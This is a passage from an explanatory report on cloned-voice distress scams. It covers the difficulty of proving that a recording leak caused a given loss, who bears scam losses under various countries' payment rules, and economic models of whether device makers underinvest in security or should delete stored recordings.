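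The studies of ordinary breaches would also miss most distress scams, because they measure harm to the person whose data leaked. Ruth's credit file would show nothing after a scammer used her voice, and she would have no loss to report in a survey on identity theft. Her father lost the money, but he was never in the leaked data. Researchers would have to follow the families and employers of the people in a leak, which is much harder than checking the people themselves.

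Cloned-voice scams are also much rarer than card fraud, so a leak could easily cause more of them without anyone noticing. Suppose that in a normal year, scammers use a cloned voice to take money from the family or employer of one person in 10,000 (an invented rate). Among the 40,000 people reportedly affected by the Mercor theft, that would average four scams a year. If the theft doubled the risk, there would be about eight. But even without the theft, there would be eight or more in about one year in twenty, so a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance.

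### The chance that a leak caused one victim's loss

Suppose researchers overcame these problems and studied a much larger leak. Based on similar people whose voices had not leaked, they expected 100 cloned-voice scams among the families of people whose voices had leaked, but they found 110. These numbers are invented too.

The best estimate is that the leak caused 10 of the 110 scams. If nothing distinguishes those 10 from the rest, each victim's chance that the leak was to blame is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. This is the probability of causation:

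(scams that occurred − scams expected anyway) ÷ scams that occurred

A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. With a 9% chance that the leak caused any given victim's loss, all 110 victims would fail that test, including the 10 who lost money because of the leak. If each victim lost £4,000, the leak did £40,000 of damage and the maker would pay none of it. The average victim would pass the test only if the leak more than doubled the risk, bringing the total to more than 200 scams.

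The total is uncertain as well. If 100 scams are normal, chance alone would produce 110 or more about one time in six. A company could reasonably argue that the extra 10 were unrelated to its recordings.

Frontier Economics' estimates show how much the result depends on what leaked. The right-hand column below applies the same formula to its figures for how much fraud risk increases in the first six months after a breach.

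| Data exposed | Increase in fraud risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or card details | 119% | 54% |
| Comprehensive personal information | 18% | 15% |
| Limited personal information, such as names and addresses | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Only the victims whose bank or card details leaked would pass, and they would barely do so. There is no comparable figure for voice recordings. For the average speaker to pass, a leak would have to more than double the risk, which seems unlikely if most of the speakers already have videos online.

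Evidence about the individual can change the probability of causation. Suppose researchers expected 5 scams among the few leaked speakers with no public audio, and 12 occurred. Among everyone else they expected 95, and 98 occurred. The totals are still 100 and 110, but the probability of causation is now 58% for victims in the first group (7 ÷ 12) and 3% for the others. A victim who could show that the speaker had no public audio would therefore have a much stronger case than one relying on the 9% average (10 ÷ 110). The researchers would need to choose the groups in advance, because dividing the 110 scams in enough different ways would eventually produce a group with a high probability by chance.

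In practice, nobody has the data for either calculation. The maker knows whose voices leaked, but banks and police record a scam under the name of the person who paid. To discover that a man who lost £4,000 has a daughter, Ruth, whose voice was in the leak, someone would have to compare the two lists and know that the two are related.

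## Working out who pays after a scam

Almost nobody can tie a scam to a particular leak, so payment rules usually determine who bears the loss. Under those rules, the outcome depends on how the money moved and who told the bank to move it, regardless of where the criminal got the voice recording.

### Who gave the instruction

A customer of a Polish bank was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. It led to a copy of her bank's website, where she typed in her login details, and the criminal used them to transfer about €700 out of her account. The bank refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent. In a ruling announced on 15 October, the Court of Justice of the European Union said the bank had to refund her immediately (*Payment services*, 2026). The bank could try to reclaim the money later, but it would have to prove her gross negligence.

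Ruth's father made the transfer himself, though the caller had deceived him just as thoroughly. Lawyers call the Polish payment "unauthorised" because a thief gave the instruction, and the father's "authorised" because the bank did what its own customer asked. Banks in many countries have to refund most unauthorised payments, but far fewer banks have to refund authorised ones.

Who pays for cloned-voice fraud also depends on whether the payment was authorised. If a criminal uses a clone of Ruth's voice to get past her bank's voice check and empty her account, the payment is unauthorised and the bank normally bears the loss. If the criminal uses the same clone to trick her father into sending money, the payment is authorised and he normally bears the loss.

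### One loss of $15,000

Sharon Brightwell, the Florida woman who thought she heard her daughter crying, handed $15,000 in cash to a driver. The table shows who would normally bear a loss of that size if the money had been sent by another route or from another country. It assumes that the payer is a private individual who reports the scam quickly, and that nobody recovers the money from the criminal.

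| How the money leaves | Where | Who is left with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cash to a courier | US, UK, EU, Singapore, Australia | The payer |
| Cryptocurrency | US, UK, EU, Singapore, Australia | Usually the payer |
| Card payment the payer makes | US, UK, EU, Singapore, Australia | The payer, unless a dispute through the card company succeeds |
| Domestic bank transfer a thief makes | US, UK, EU, Australia | Usually the account holder's bank |
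| Domestic bank transfer a thief makes | Singapore | The bank or phone company if it broke a listed duty, otherwise often the account holder |
| Domestic bank transfer the payer makes | UK | The sending and receiving banks, half each |
| Domestic bank transfer the payer makes | US, EU, Singapore | The payer |
| Domestic bank transfer the payer makes | Australia | The payer, unless a regulated firm failed in its duties |

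Cash is the simplest case. Brightwell's bank owed her $15,000 and paid it to her, and it had no control over what she did with the notes afterwards. In 2025 the FBI counted about 725 complaints about scams in which couriers collected gold or cash, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. The callers mostly posed as officials or technical support staff, so few of these cases are likely to have involved a relative's voice.

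Paying a scammer in cryptocurrency often takes two steps. The victim moves money from a bank to an account in their own name at an exchange, then buys the currency and sends it to the scammer. The bank can say that the victim only moved money to their own account, and the exchange can say that it delivered the currency they bought.

### What US law leaves to the payer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects American consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft generally loses no more than $50. After that the limit is usually $500, though a customer who doesn't report fraudulent transfers on a statement for more than 60 days can lose more. Separate state laws cover most wire transfers and make it easier for the bank to argue that it followed a reasonable security procedure.

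None of this normally helps a parent who makes the transfer themselves, because the Act defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without authority.

PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026) reports that a US House committee advanced bills on 30 June that would give banks more flexibility to fight payment fraud. More freedom to stop suspicious transfers could save a parent's money, but it would not oblige banks to refund money already lost.

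### The UK's refund scheme

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who fall for an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which the victim makes the transfer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, sets out the terms.

The sending firm normally has five business days to refund the customer, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving firm pays half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100. If Ruth's father loses £11,000 (roughly $15,000) and his bank deducts the full £100, he gets back £10,900 and each bank pays £5,450.

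His bank can refuse to refund him if he was careless enough to breach the "consumer standard of caution", which requires customers to take note of warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report where necessary. The bank can't apply the standard or the £100 deduction if he was vulnerable in a way that materially affected his ability to protect himself. He also has to claim within 13 months.

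The scheme covers only the UK's two main bank transfer systems, Faster Payments and CHAPS. It excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and transfers between a customer's own accounts unless someone else controlled the receiving one. *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, from Which?, adds that the scheme does not cover card payments. Deborah Del Mastro wired her money to Mexico, so the scheme would not have covered her even if she had lived in London.

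According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), victims got back £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, which was 88% of the money lost in eligible claims. There were about 301,500 eligible claims, so the average refund was about £1,050. Frontier Economics found that victims got back 65% of all APP losses, up from 54% before the scheme. Its rate is lower than 88% because it includes many losses that the rules exclude. The Payment Systems Regulator has also quoted 97% for claims within the scheme, which it must have calculated differently from the 88%.

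The outcome still depends partly on where a person banks. Frontier Economics found that individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of their customers' APP losses, although some of this gap comes from how firms record cases. One firm turned down more than a quarter of claims for the customer's lack of caution, while others turned down none for that reason. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable.

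In a January 2025 survey, only about half of APP scam victims had sought a refund, and only 24% of consumers knew the refund scheme existed.

### The EU's narrower rule

The EU is about to extend refunds to some authorised payments. Under its new Payment Services Regulation, a bank will have to refund a consumer if a fraudster tricks them into paying by posing as that bank and using its phone number, email address or other channels. To get the refund, the customer has to tell the bank and the police. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) points out that the rule does not cover a payment to someone posing as a relative.

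The refund leaves out the scam for which leaked recordings are most useful, in which a criminal poses as Ruth and needs her voice. It covers the one for which they are least useful, in which a criminal poses as a bank employee and can use any confident voice, because customers don't know what the employee sounds like.

According to the agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), the limit exists because refunding every fraudulent payment would be disproportionate and very expensive for payment firms, and might make customers less vigilant. But the text also says that courts should consider the conditions under which a customer gave consent, and that manipulation can affect the "integrity" of that consent. A payer could argue in court that consent obtained with a cloned voice was not consent, but it is unclear how often that would work.

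In a dispute over a phone scam, a bank can't infer gross negligence from a customer's failure to produce evidence they couldn't reasonably be expected to have. The text gives recordings of voice calls as an example. If a payment was unauthorised and the bank has objective reasons to suspect the customer of gross negligence, it will be able to investigate for up to 15 business days before refunding. This rule would undo part of October's ruling in the Polish case.

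None of this is law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief gives 14 December as the date for the final vote. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so customers are unlikely to get refunds under it before autumn 2028.

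### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, gives banks and phone companies duties against phishing, such as sending real-time alerts and filtering scam text messages. When a thief uses stolen login details, the bank pays if it broke any of its duties, and the phone company pays if only the phone company broke one. If neither did, the customer has no claim under the framework. Payments that the victim authorised are not covered.

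Singapore relies more on blocking those payments. A law passed in January 2025 allows the police to order banks to restrict the account of someone who appears to be falling for a scam but won't believe it. The law might help in a distress scam, in which a frightened parent may ignore every warning from the bank, but it doesn't help a parent who has already paid.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in early 2025, requires firms in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The government planned to start with banks, phone companies and some digital platforms. A victim has no automatic right to a refund but can seek compensation from a firm that failed in its duties, and several firms may have to share the cost. Because the duties cover only designated industries, an assessor should check which ones the government had designated when the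 victim paid.

### The speaker as a second victim

Ruth can't claim under any of these schemes, because she made no payment. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) offers a way to still count her among the people affected. It examines 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 and groups the people affected according to their relation to the speech generator. People may be the subject of the generated speech, interact with it, suffer because of it, or be excluded from the technology.

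In a distress scam, the clone imitates Ruth's voice and her father takes the call. If her parents share their savings, her mother also loses money, though she never heard the call. Hutiri and colleagues describe a more violent version, in which criminals use synthetic voices to send armed police to a stranger's home. The people inside then face a raid because of a voice the police heard.

Ruth may feel guilty about a call she never made. Relatives might wonder whether she was involved, and an employer could question an employee more closely if someone used a clone of the employee's voice to approve a transfer. Ruth also has to warn her grandparents, her friends and her workplace, and ask her bank to stop accepting her voice as proof of identity.

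Suppose the daughter spends ten hours warning people, and her time is worth £15 an hour. That comes to £150, far less than the £11,000 her father paid. But speakers may have to do the same work even when the payer hangs up. If 40 calls fail for each one that succeeds, and each of those 40 speakers spends ten hours warning people, their time is worth £6,000, which a count of successful scams would leave out. These numbers are invented.

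A refund also helps the payer more than the person whose voice was copied. Ruth's father can get his money back within a week, but the criminals still have her voice and can call her grandmother next month. The public servant who told Sharma and colleagues about repeated fake calls in his voice had the same problem, which no payment rule addresses.

### Age, savings and insurance

Americans aged 60 and over bore 39% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. AARP's *New FBI Report* puts that amount at $352 million, not all of it from cloned voices. They bore a similar share, 37% ($7.7 billion), of losses from all internet crime, so these figures give little reason to think that AI has shifted fraud towards older people.

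In the FBI's figures for all internet crime, people aged 60 and over lost an average of about $38,000 per complaint, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Older people tend to have more savings to lose, and retired people have fewer chances to earn the money back.

In the US, the largest scam losses are through payment methods that give a deceived payer little or no right to a refund. AARP puts the losses through bank transfers and cryptocurrency at more than $4 billion. Credit cards and payment apps were the most common methods in scams reported to the Federal Trade Commission, but they accounted for only $736.9 million of the losses.

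A household with $20,000 in savings loses three-quarters of it in a $15,000 scam, while a household with $500,000 loses 3%. Even a refund can come too late for the first household, which may have to pay rent while a bank investigates.

Companies have defences that few families have. A firm can require a second person to approve large transfers, or tell staff to call back on a known number. It can also buy insurance against employees being tricked into sending money, although these policies often have a lower payout limit for this than for other crimes. The Council of the EU's text allows different rules for business customers because they are usually better able to assess the risk of fraud and protect themselves.

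That is a fair description of Arup, but less so of a building firm with 30 staff and one bookkeeper. The UK scheme covers microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten employees) and smaller charities, so the building firm would have no right to a refund. Without insurance, it could be worse off than a pensioner with the same bank. Reported APP losses from business and other non-personal accounts were £76 million in 2025.

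### The case for making banks pay

Ruth's father knows only what he heard in one frightening phone call. His bank can see that he has never paid this account before and has never sent £11,000 to anyone. The receiving bank may know that the account opened last week and that money leaves it within minutes of arriving. Either bank could hold the transfer while he rings his daughter. If the banks have to refund him, they have a financial reason to build systems that catch and hold payments like this one.

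The UK results suggest that the incentive works. Frontier Economics estimates that losses to APP scams over Faster Payments were 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the highest rates of scam payments cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with unusually high rates would probably have moved closer to the average anyway, but many firms told the researchers that the scheme had prompted or sped up their spending on prevention.

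Making refunds compulsory did not increase the total firms paid in refunds, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. But they spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on prevention, claims handling and compliance. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

Some of the fraud may only have moved to other kinds of payment. Losses from APP scams involving international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and those from payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though crypto scams were already growing. If the scheme caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, and also prevented another £18 million of scams that victims have yet to report, its net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The comparison also assumes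 that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the scheme. Frontier Economics thinks it would have grown, which would make the true benefit larger, but the scheme started for every firm at once, so there are no firms outside it to compare with.

### Whether refunds make people careless

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) considered it, among other costs, when it proposed lowering the maximum refund to £85,000 from the £415,000 it had originally planned.

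UK firms have rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution, and the regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less careful. But the low rejection rate may partly reflect how hard carelessness is to prove. Firms told Frontier Economics that the standard is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. And if only 24% of people know about the scheme, most cannot have become less careful because of it. Their behaviour might change as more of them find out.

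FF News reports that, in the regulator's research, victims who got a refund felt more vigilant afterwards. But they had just been through a scam, and the worry about moral hazard, that people will take less care if they expect a refund, is mainly about people who haven't been scammed.

The worry that refunds encourage people to take risks is probably weakest for distress scams. Someone tempted by a suspiciously cheap car might take the chance if the bank will cover the loss, but a father who believes his daughter is in a police cell is unlikely to be thinking about his refund rights. A country that didn't want to refund every scam could therefore make a reasonable case for covering scams that impersonate relatives before those that offer fake bargains. The EU has instead chosen to cover scams that impersonate banks.

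### Whether the cost gets back to the maker

Making banks liable for scam losses does not reduce the number of recordings that device companies keep. Ruth's speaker company has the same reasons to keep her audio whether her father or his bank loses the £11,000. The company might even face less pressure, because her father is less likely to look for someone to sue if he has his money back. Banks may also recover some of the cost through higher charges or lower interest on savings, so customers who have never owned a voice device would pay part of it.

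Some rules pass costs beyond the banks. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says that online platforms will be liable to payment firms that have refunded customers if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This would cover a platform that leaves up a fake advert after a warning, but not a toy maker whose old recordings helped a criminal make a phone call. Australia's framework could make a phone company or platform share the loss, but the government did not plan to include voice device makers among the first industries covered.

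The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to publish a report in December on the platforms and services that fraudsters use most to reach victims, and to consult on collecting this data every year. For a distress scam, the data might show that the fraudster phoned the victim but not where they got the voice.

A bank that has refunded a customer could in principle try to recover the money from the firm that lost the recording, but it would have the same difficulty as the customer in tracing the scam to that firm. The bank does have the advantage of seeing many cases. If banks asked every victim of a distress scam to name the person whose voice they heard, investigators could compare those names with the people in a known leak.

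## Estimating the cost that retention puts on others

A device maker that doesn't pay for the scams its recordings make possible may keep recordings that cost other people more than they are worth. Nobody has measured that cost for voice recordings, but an assessor can work out how common such scams would have to be for deleting the recordings to be the better choice.

### Who pays when security fails

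When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, an American bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) reports that banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

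The comparison doesn't prove that liability made the difference, because banking also differs between countries in other ways. But the explanation is plausible, and Anderson and Moore apply it more widely in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). They argue that a system is especially likely to fail when the people guarding it are not the ones who suffer if it does. They compare insecure computers to air pollution, because an infected machine can attack other people's systems. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) calls the result "rational underinvestment", since the firm has judged its own interests correctly.

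Customers could correct this by paying more for products that delete recordings. Anderson and Moore use a well-known example about used cars to explain why customers may not. Suppose half the cars for sale in a town are worth $2,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers won't pay $2,000 for a car that may be a bad one, so the owners of good cars stop selling and the price falls towards $1,000. A parent choosing between two talking bears has the same problem, because nothing on the box shows which maker really deletes the audio.

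Even a well-informed parent would mostly be protecting their own family. *Navigating Data Security Challenges* (Miller, 2024) points out that pressure from customers doesn't work well when most of the people harmed by a breach are not customers. *Why the Equifax Breach Should Not Have Mattered* (Lohstroh, 2018) contrasts Equifax, the standard example, with a card company, which serves the people whose data it holds. Equifax's customers were other businesses, so the people in its files could not take their business elsewhere. Ruth's father can't either, because he is not a customer of the company that makes the speaker.

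### How much a firm spends to protect itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of data if it considers only its own losses. Spending makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should therefore stop when another dollar of security would save less than a dollar of its expected loss. In symbols, it chooses the spending z that gives the largest value of

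(v − S(z)) × D − z

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra spending, and S(z) is the chance with it. D is what a successful attack would cost the firm, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks.

Suppose D is €400,000 and v is 64%, so the firm's expected loss is €256,000. Suppose also that spending €100,000 would halve the chance of success and spending €200,000 would cut it to a third. The firm then does best by spending €60,000, which lowers the chance of success to 40% and the expected loss by €96,000, to €160,000. Spending another €20,000 would reduce the expected loss by only about €17,800, less than the firm would spend.

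The €60,000 is about 23% of the original expected loss. A breach function describes how fast spending reduces the chance that an attack succeeds. For the two families of breach function that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the original expected loss. For the function in this example, the limit is 25%.

A firm shouldn't treat 37% as a target or assume that it applies to every kind of security. Gordon and Loeb assumed that even a small sum helps and that new security has no fixed costs. With other breach functions, the best amount to invest can approach the whole expected loss.

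One of their less famous results matters more for stored recordings. In their second family of functions, very vulnerable data is so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing extra on it. In one example, extra security is worth its cost only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. A store of recordings that staff, contractors and several suppliers can all open may well be above that range. Deletion might then be the only affordable protection, but the model leaves it out. The firm in the model can change only the chance of a breach, not how much data a breach can expose.

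### Adding other people's losses

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the model to include losses that fall outside the firm. *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), by the French privacy regulator CNIL, uses this extension to show how much a firm underspends. Its example matches the one above, with a private loss of €400,000 and spending of €60,000.

| Outside loss, as a share of the firm's own | Best spending for the firm | Best spending for everyone | Shortfall |
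|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €60,000 | €60,000 | 0% |
| 20% | €60,000 | €75,271 | 20% |
| 100% | €60,000 | €126,274 | 52% |
| 200% | €60,000 | €177,128 | 66% |

In the third row, a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm. If the firm spent about €66,000 more, it would prevent about €94,000 of expected losses. But half of those losses would have fallen on outsiders, so the firm would save only about €47,000.

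CNIL thinks outside losses are unlikely to be below 20% of a firm's own and concludes that companies probably underinvest by 20% to 66%. That range comes from one example, and it stops at 66% only because the table ends there. A different breach function, or outside losses of three times the firm's own, would give a different range. CNIL's argument is therefore better evidence that companies underinvest than of how much they do.

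To place a smart speaker in the right row of the table, an assessor would need to know how much a leak of its recordings would cost people outside the firm.

### A formula for stored recordings

The expected outside loss from fraud, per user per year, is

q × f × s × L

All the values below are illustrative. To keep the arithmetic simple, each user is one recorded speaker.

| Input | Meaning | Example value | What is known |
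|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the recordings leak in a given year | 2% | Several toy makers and voice services have had leaks, but there is no reliable yearly rate |
| f | Share of leaked speakers whose voices criminals use because of the leak | 0.01% or 1% | Unknown |
| s | Share of those attempts that succeed | 10% | Unknown, because listening tests don't measure payments |
| L | Average loss when an attempt succeeds | $15,000 | Individual cases only; this is what Sharon Brightwell lost |

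The word "because" in the definition of f excludes a scam that would have happened anyway with a voice taken from a public video. A scam still counts if the leak supplied only the father's phone number, provided the scammer couldn't have made the call without it.

The expected loss per user per year is $0.003 if f is 0.01% (0.02 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × $15,000) and $0.30 if f is 1%.

These amounts look small because they are averages of a rare event over many people and years. Suppose a maker with 10 million users has a leak. If criminals target 0.01% of the users, they make 1,000 attempts, and 100 families pay a total of $1.5 million. If they target 1%, 10,000 families lose a total of $150 million.

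Now suppose that keeping the recordings is worth $1 per user per year to the maker. Fraud losses alone outweigh that value only if f is more than about 3.3%:

$1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.1 × $15,000) = 0.033

For the maker with 10 million users, that means more than 333,000 attempts after one leak. The result depends just as much on the other inputs, as the last row of the next table shows. The table keeps s at 10% and L at $15,000.

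| Example | q | f | Outside loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals rarely use the leak | 2% | 0.01% | $0.003 |
| Criminals use it widely | 2% | 1% | $0.30 |
| Break-even point | 2% | 3.3% | $1.00 |
| Widely used leak from a maker with poor security | 20% | 1% | $3.00 |

A toy maker that leaves its database open therefore reaches the break-even point at a tenth of the targeting rate, about 0.33%. Using Gallup's average loss for scams of all kinds, $5,578, as L would cut every result by nearly two-thirds.

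### Whether the numbers are plausible

As a rough check, even the highest estimate of 2025 losses from cloned-voice scams against American families comes to only about $1 per household. If every household had one person whose voice was recorded, leaks from voice devices would have to cause almost all of that loss to reach the break-even point, but no investigator has publicly traced even one scam to such a leak. Losses from a typical product in a typical year therefore seem unlikely to reach the break-even point.

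The check is weaker for rare disasters, because the 2025 losses can't show what would happen if someone stole a large maker's recordings. With a 2% chance each year, a maker could easily go 20 years without a leak and then have one that cost $150 million.

The Target breach also suggests that f could be higher than 0.01%. By the lower social cost estimate for that breach, about 0.9% of the stolen card records led to an extra victim. The equivalent figure in the voice formula is f × s, which is 0.001% in the table's first row and 0.1% in the second. Card thieves can test numbers automatically, whereas distress scammers have had to call and persuade people one at a time. Software that can hold a phone conversation may narrow that gap.

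An assessor who can't justify a value for f can instead calculate how high f must be for fraud alone to justify deleting the recordings, then judge whether that rate is plausible. For this maker, criminals would have to target one leaked speaker in 30. If no assessor believes they would, fraud alone is a poor reason to delete the recordings. If the maker's security is bad and its files include names and relatives' phone numbers, the required rate may be one in 300, which is harder to dismiss.

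### When the maker and everyone else want different things

A maker responds to the part of the loss that it bears itself. For example, it might bear 20% through compensation, fines and lost sales. If keeping the recordings is worth $1 per user to the maker, it will delete them only when the outside loss exceeds $5 per user ($1 ÷ 0.2). If fraud is the only harm counted, society as a whole would be better off with deletion once the loss exceeded $1 per user.

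| Outside loss per user per year | Cost to the maker at 20% | What the maker does | Best choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.06 | Keeps the recordings | Keep |
| $3.00 | $0.60 | Keeps the recordings | Delete |
| $6.00 | $1.20 | Deletes the recordings | Delete |

The maker's choice is wrong only in the middle row. In the first row, the recordings are worth more than the expected harm, even though retention puts a cost on other people and the maker may spend too little on security. The existence of an externality is therefore not enough to show that the maker should delete the data.

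The middle range is wider when the maker bears a smaller share. It runs from $1 to $2 if the maker's share is 50%, and from $1 to $20 if it is 5%.

### What breaches cost the firms that have them

Firms might be expected to fear losing customers more than any other cost of a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines whether Home Depot, the largest US home improvement chain, lost customers after a breach in which criminals stole 56 million card numbers. The news broke on 2 September 2014. The study uses 20 weeks of debit card sales at 302 stores, all processed through one large bank.

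Every store belonged to the breached company, Home Depot, so there was no obvious unaffected group for comparison. The researchers instead compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with the other 114. Angry customers could easily switch to a nearby Lowe's, so if they were punishing Home Depot, sales at the stores near one should have fallen relative to sales at the others.

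The estimated effect on sales was approximately zero, and it stayed small whatever distance the researchers used, from one to six miles. But the estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 0.09, so the data are compatible with anything from a 16% fall to a 19% rise. The range for store visits is narrower, from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 7%.

The study is good evidence against a large loss of customers, but only weak evidence against smaller losses. It could not have detected a 1% fall, which would have cost Home Depot about $150 million in sales over the ten weeks. It would also have missed customers who cut their spending equally at both groups of stores.

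Other research has found that customers do react to breaches. Hydari and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika of a retailer that had a breach in only one of its sales channels. Customers spent less through that channel and moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect faded over time. CNIL cites evidence that customers tend to leave for competitors after a large breach, while a smaller one can damage confidence in the whole industry. A careful toy maker might therefore lose sales because of a careless rival's breach, which reduces the reward for being careful.

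Share prices also fall after breaches, according to the studies CNIL reviews, though the falls are generally small except in the rare cases that attract heavy media coverage. Miller adds that a chief executive may lose their job after a serious breach. That risk may influence the decision-maker more than a cost spread over all the shareholders.

Some breach costs have nothing to do with retention. A cyberattack on Derichebourg, a French recycling company, cost it an estimated €15 million to €20 million because its operating software stopped working. Deleting old recordings would not prevent such a loss, so an assessor should exclude losses of this kind from the maker's share.

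### A few dollars per person

Settlements are easier to count. *Estimating Harm in Invasion of Privacy and Data Breach Disputes* (Mani, Corus and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 high-profile US data breach class actions that settled between 2018 and 2021. The amounts ranged from $0.61 per person at Yahoo to $5.74 at Quest Diagnostics, a medical testing company, and seven of the 11 were between $1 and $5. Equifax's consumer fund of $380.5 million came to $2.59 for each of 147 million people.

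These figures include lawyers' fees and administration, so the people affected got less on average. But some of the figures are minimums. The Experian settlement is listed at $1.47 per person, but its estimated total was about $10.77 per person. Edgeworth Economics' *Value of Personal Information and Data Breach Class Action Settlements* (2024) notes that Equifax also agreed to pay up to $125 million more for out-of-pocket losses if necessary, and to spend $1 billion on security. Nebraska Medicine agreed to pay up to $3,000 for a patient's extraordinary losses, with no cap on the total.

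If a maker expects to pay $3 per user after a leak, and the yearly chance of a leak is 2%, its expected cost is $0.06 per user per year. That would be the cost if every leak led to a settlement, but Miller reports that only 4% to 6% of publicly reported breaches have led to class actions. At 5%, the expected cost falls to $0.003. The true cost for a large maker is probably nearer $0.06, because lawyers concentrate on the largest and best-known breaches.

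The maker's share of the loss can then be high. If criminals target 0.01% of speakers, the fraud costs outsiders $0.003 per user, and even the lower settlement figure matches that. The money would go to Ruth, the other people in the recordings and their lawyers, while her father would get nothing. But the maker's incentives depend on how much it pays, whoever receives the money.

If criminals target 1%, the maker's expected payment of $0.06 covers a fifth of the $0.30 loss to others. If they target 10%, that loss rises to $3, but the maker may still expect to pay $0.06, or 2%. Settlements don't seem to follow harm closely, so a maker's expected payment may hardly change as its recordings become more dangerous. According to Morrison Foerster's *Privacy Litigation 2020 Year in Review*, the average settlement per person was fairly constant across major breaches, however long the parties had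 fought. Edgeworth Economics found that no data breach class action had reached a verdict by February 2024, so no judge or jury had decided what the harm was worth.

Duane Morris (2026), a US law firm, lists $309.7 million in data breach class settlements for the first half of 2026, a total large enough for firms to notice. But a toy company with few assets may be unable to pay a settlement of any size, so its expected share of the cost could be close to zero even though it is more likely to leak recordings.

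### What breach notices achieve

Hydari and colleagues argue that laws requiring firms to disclose breaches may achieve little if customers keep buying. CNIL is more optimistic, citing evidence that firms spent more on security after such laws took effect and two estimates that the laws reduced identity theft, by 2.5% and 6.1%. The two views are compatible, because a firm may act to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity even if few customers would leave, and people who are notified can protect themselves.

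CNIL used those percentages to estimate what breach notices under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, have saved. It took the cost of identity theft from a survey of 6,394 people in six European countries, then added the sales that businesses lose when victims become wary of shopping online. One study had found that card fraud victims' online purchases fell from 1.32 to 1.02 a week. CNIL concluded that notices prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses across the EU, and that companies received 82% of the benefit.

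The estimate is rough because the two percentages come from research on American laws and CNIL had to assume how quickly victims regain their confidence. It is also a poor guide to distress scams. Companies gained so much partly because they compensate most losses from identity theft, whereas a parent who sends money to a scammer often bears the whole loss. A notice about leaked recordings would go to Ruth, so it would help her father only if she warned him.

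### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only the money lost in successful scams. It leaves out the distress that scam calls cause, including failed ones, and the loss of privacy for everyone in the recordings, even if no criminal ever uses their voice.

The next table adds illustrative amounts for these harms, with q at 2% and f at 1%.

| Effect | How often it occurs | Assumed value | Per user per year |
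|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost to fraud | Each successful attempt | $15,000 | $0.30 cost |
| Fear and lost time | Each attempt | $500 | $0.10 cost |
| Loss of privacy | Each leaked speaker | $10 | $0.20 cost |
| Better speech recognition for users | Each user, every year | $0.50 | $0.50 benefit |

If criminals targeted only 0.01% of speakers, the fraud would cost $0.003 and the loss of privacy would still cost $0.20. If the loss of privacy were valued at $50 per person, its expected cost alone would equal the $1 that the recordings are worth to the maker. For many products, the case for deletion may therefore depend more on how much people mind strangers hearing them at home than on voice cloning.

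That feeling is hard to price. Mani and colleagues point out that people value privacy very differently, and that many who say they worry about it give their data away freely. A survey asking what people would pay for privacy also draws their attention to an issue they might ignore in a shop. People respond to breaches differently too. In a RAND survey that Mani and colleagues cite, 22% of people who received a breach notice did nothing, 51% changed a password or PIN, and 24% closed or switched an account. An assessor should try several values and see whether the decision changes.

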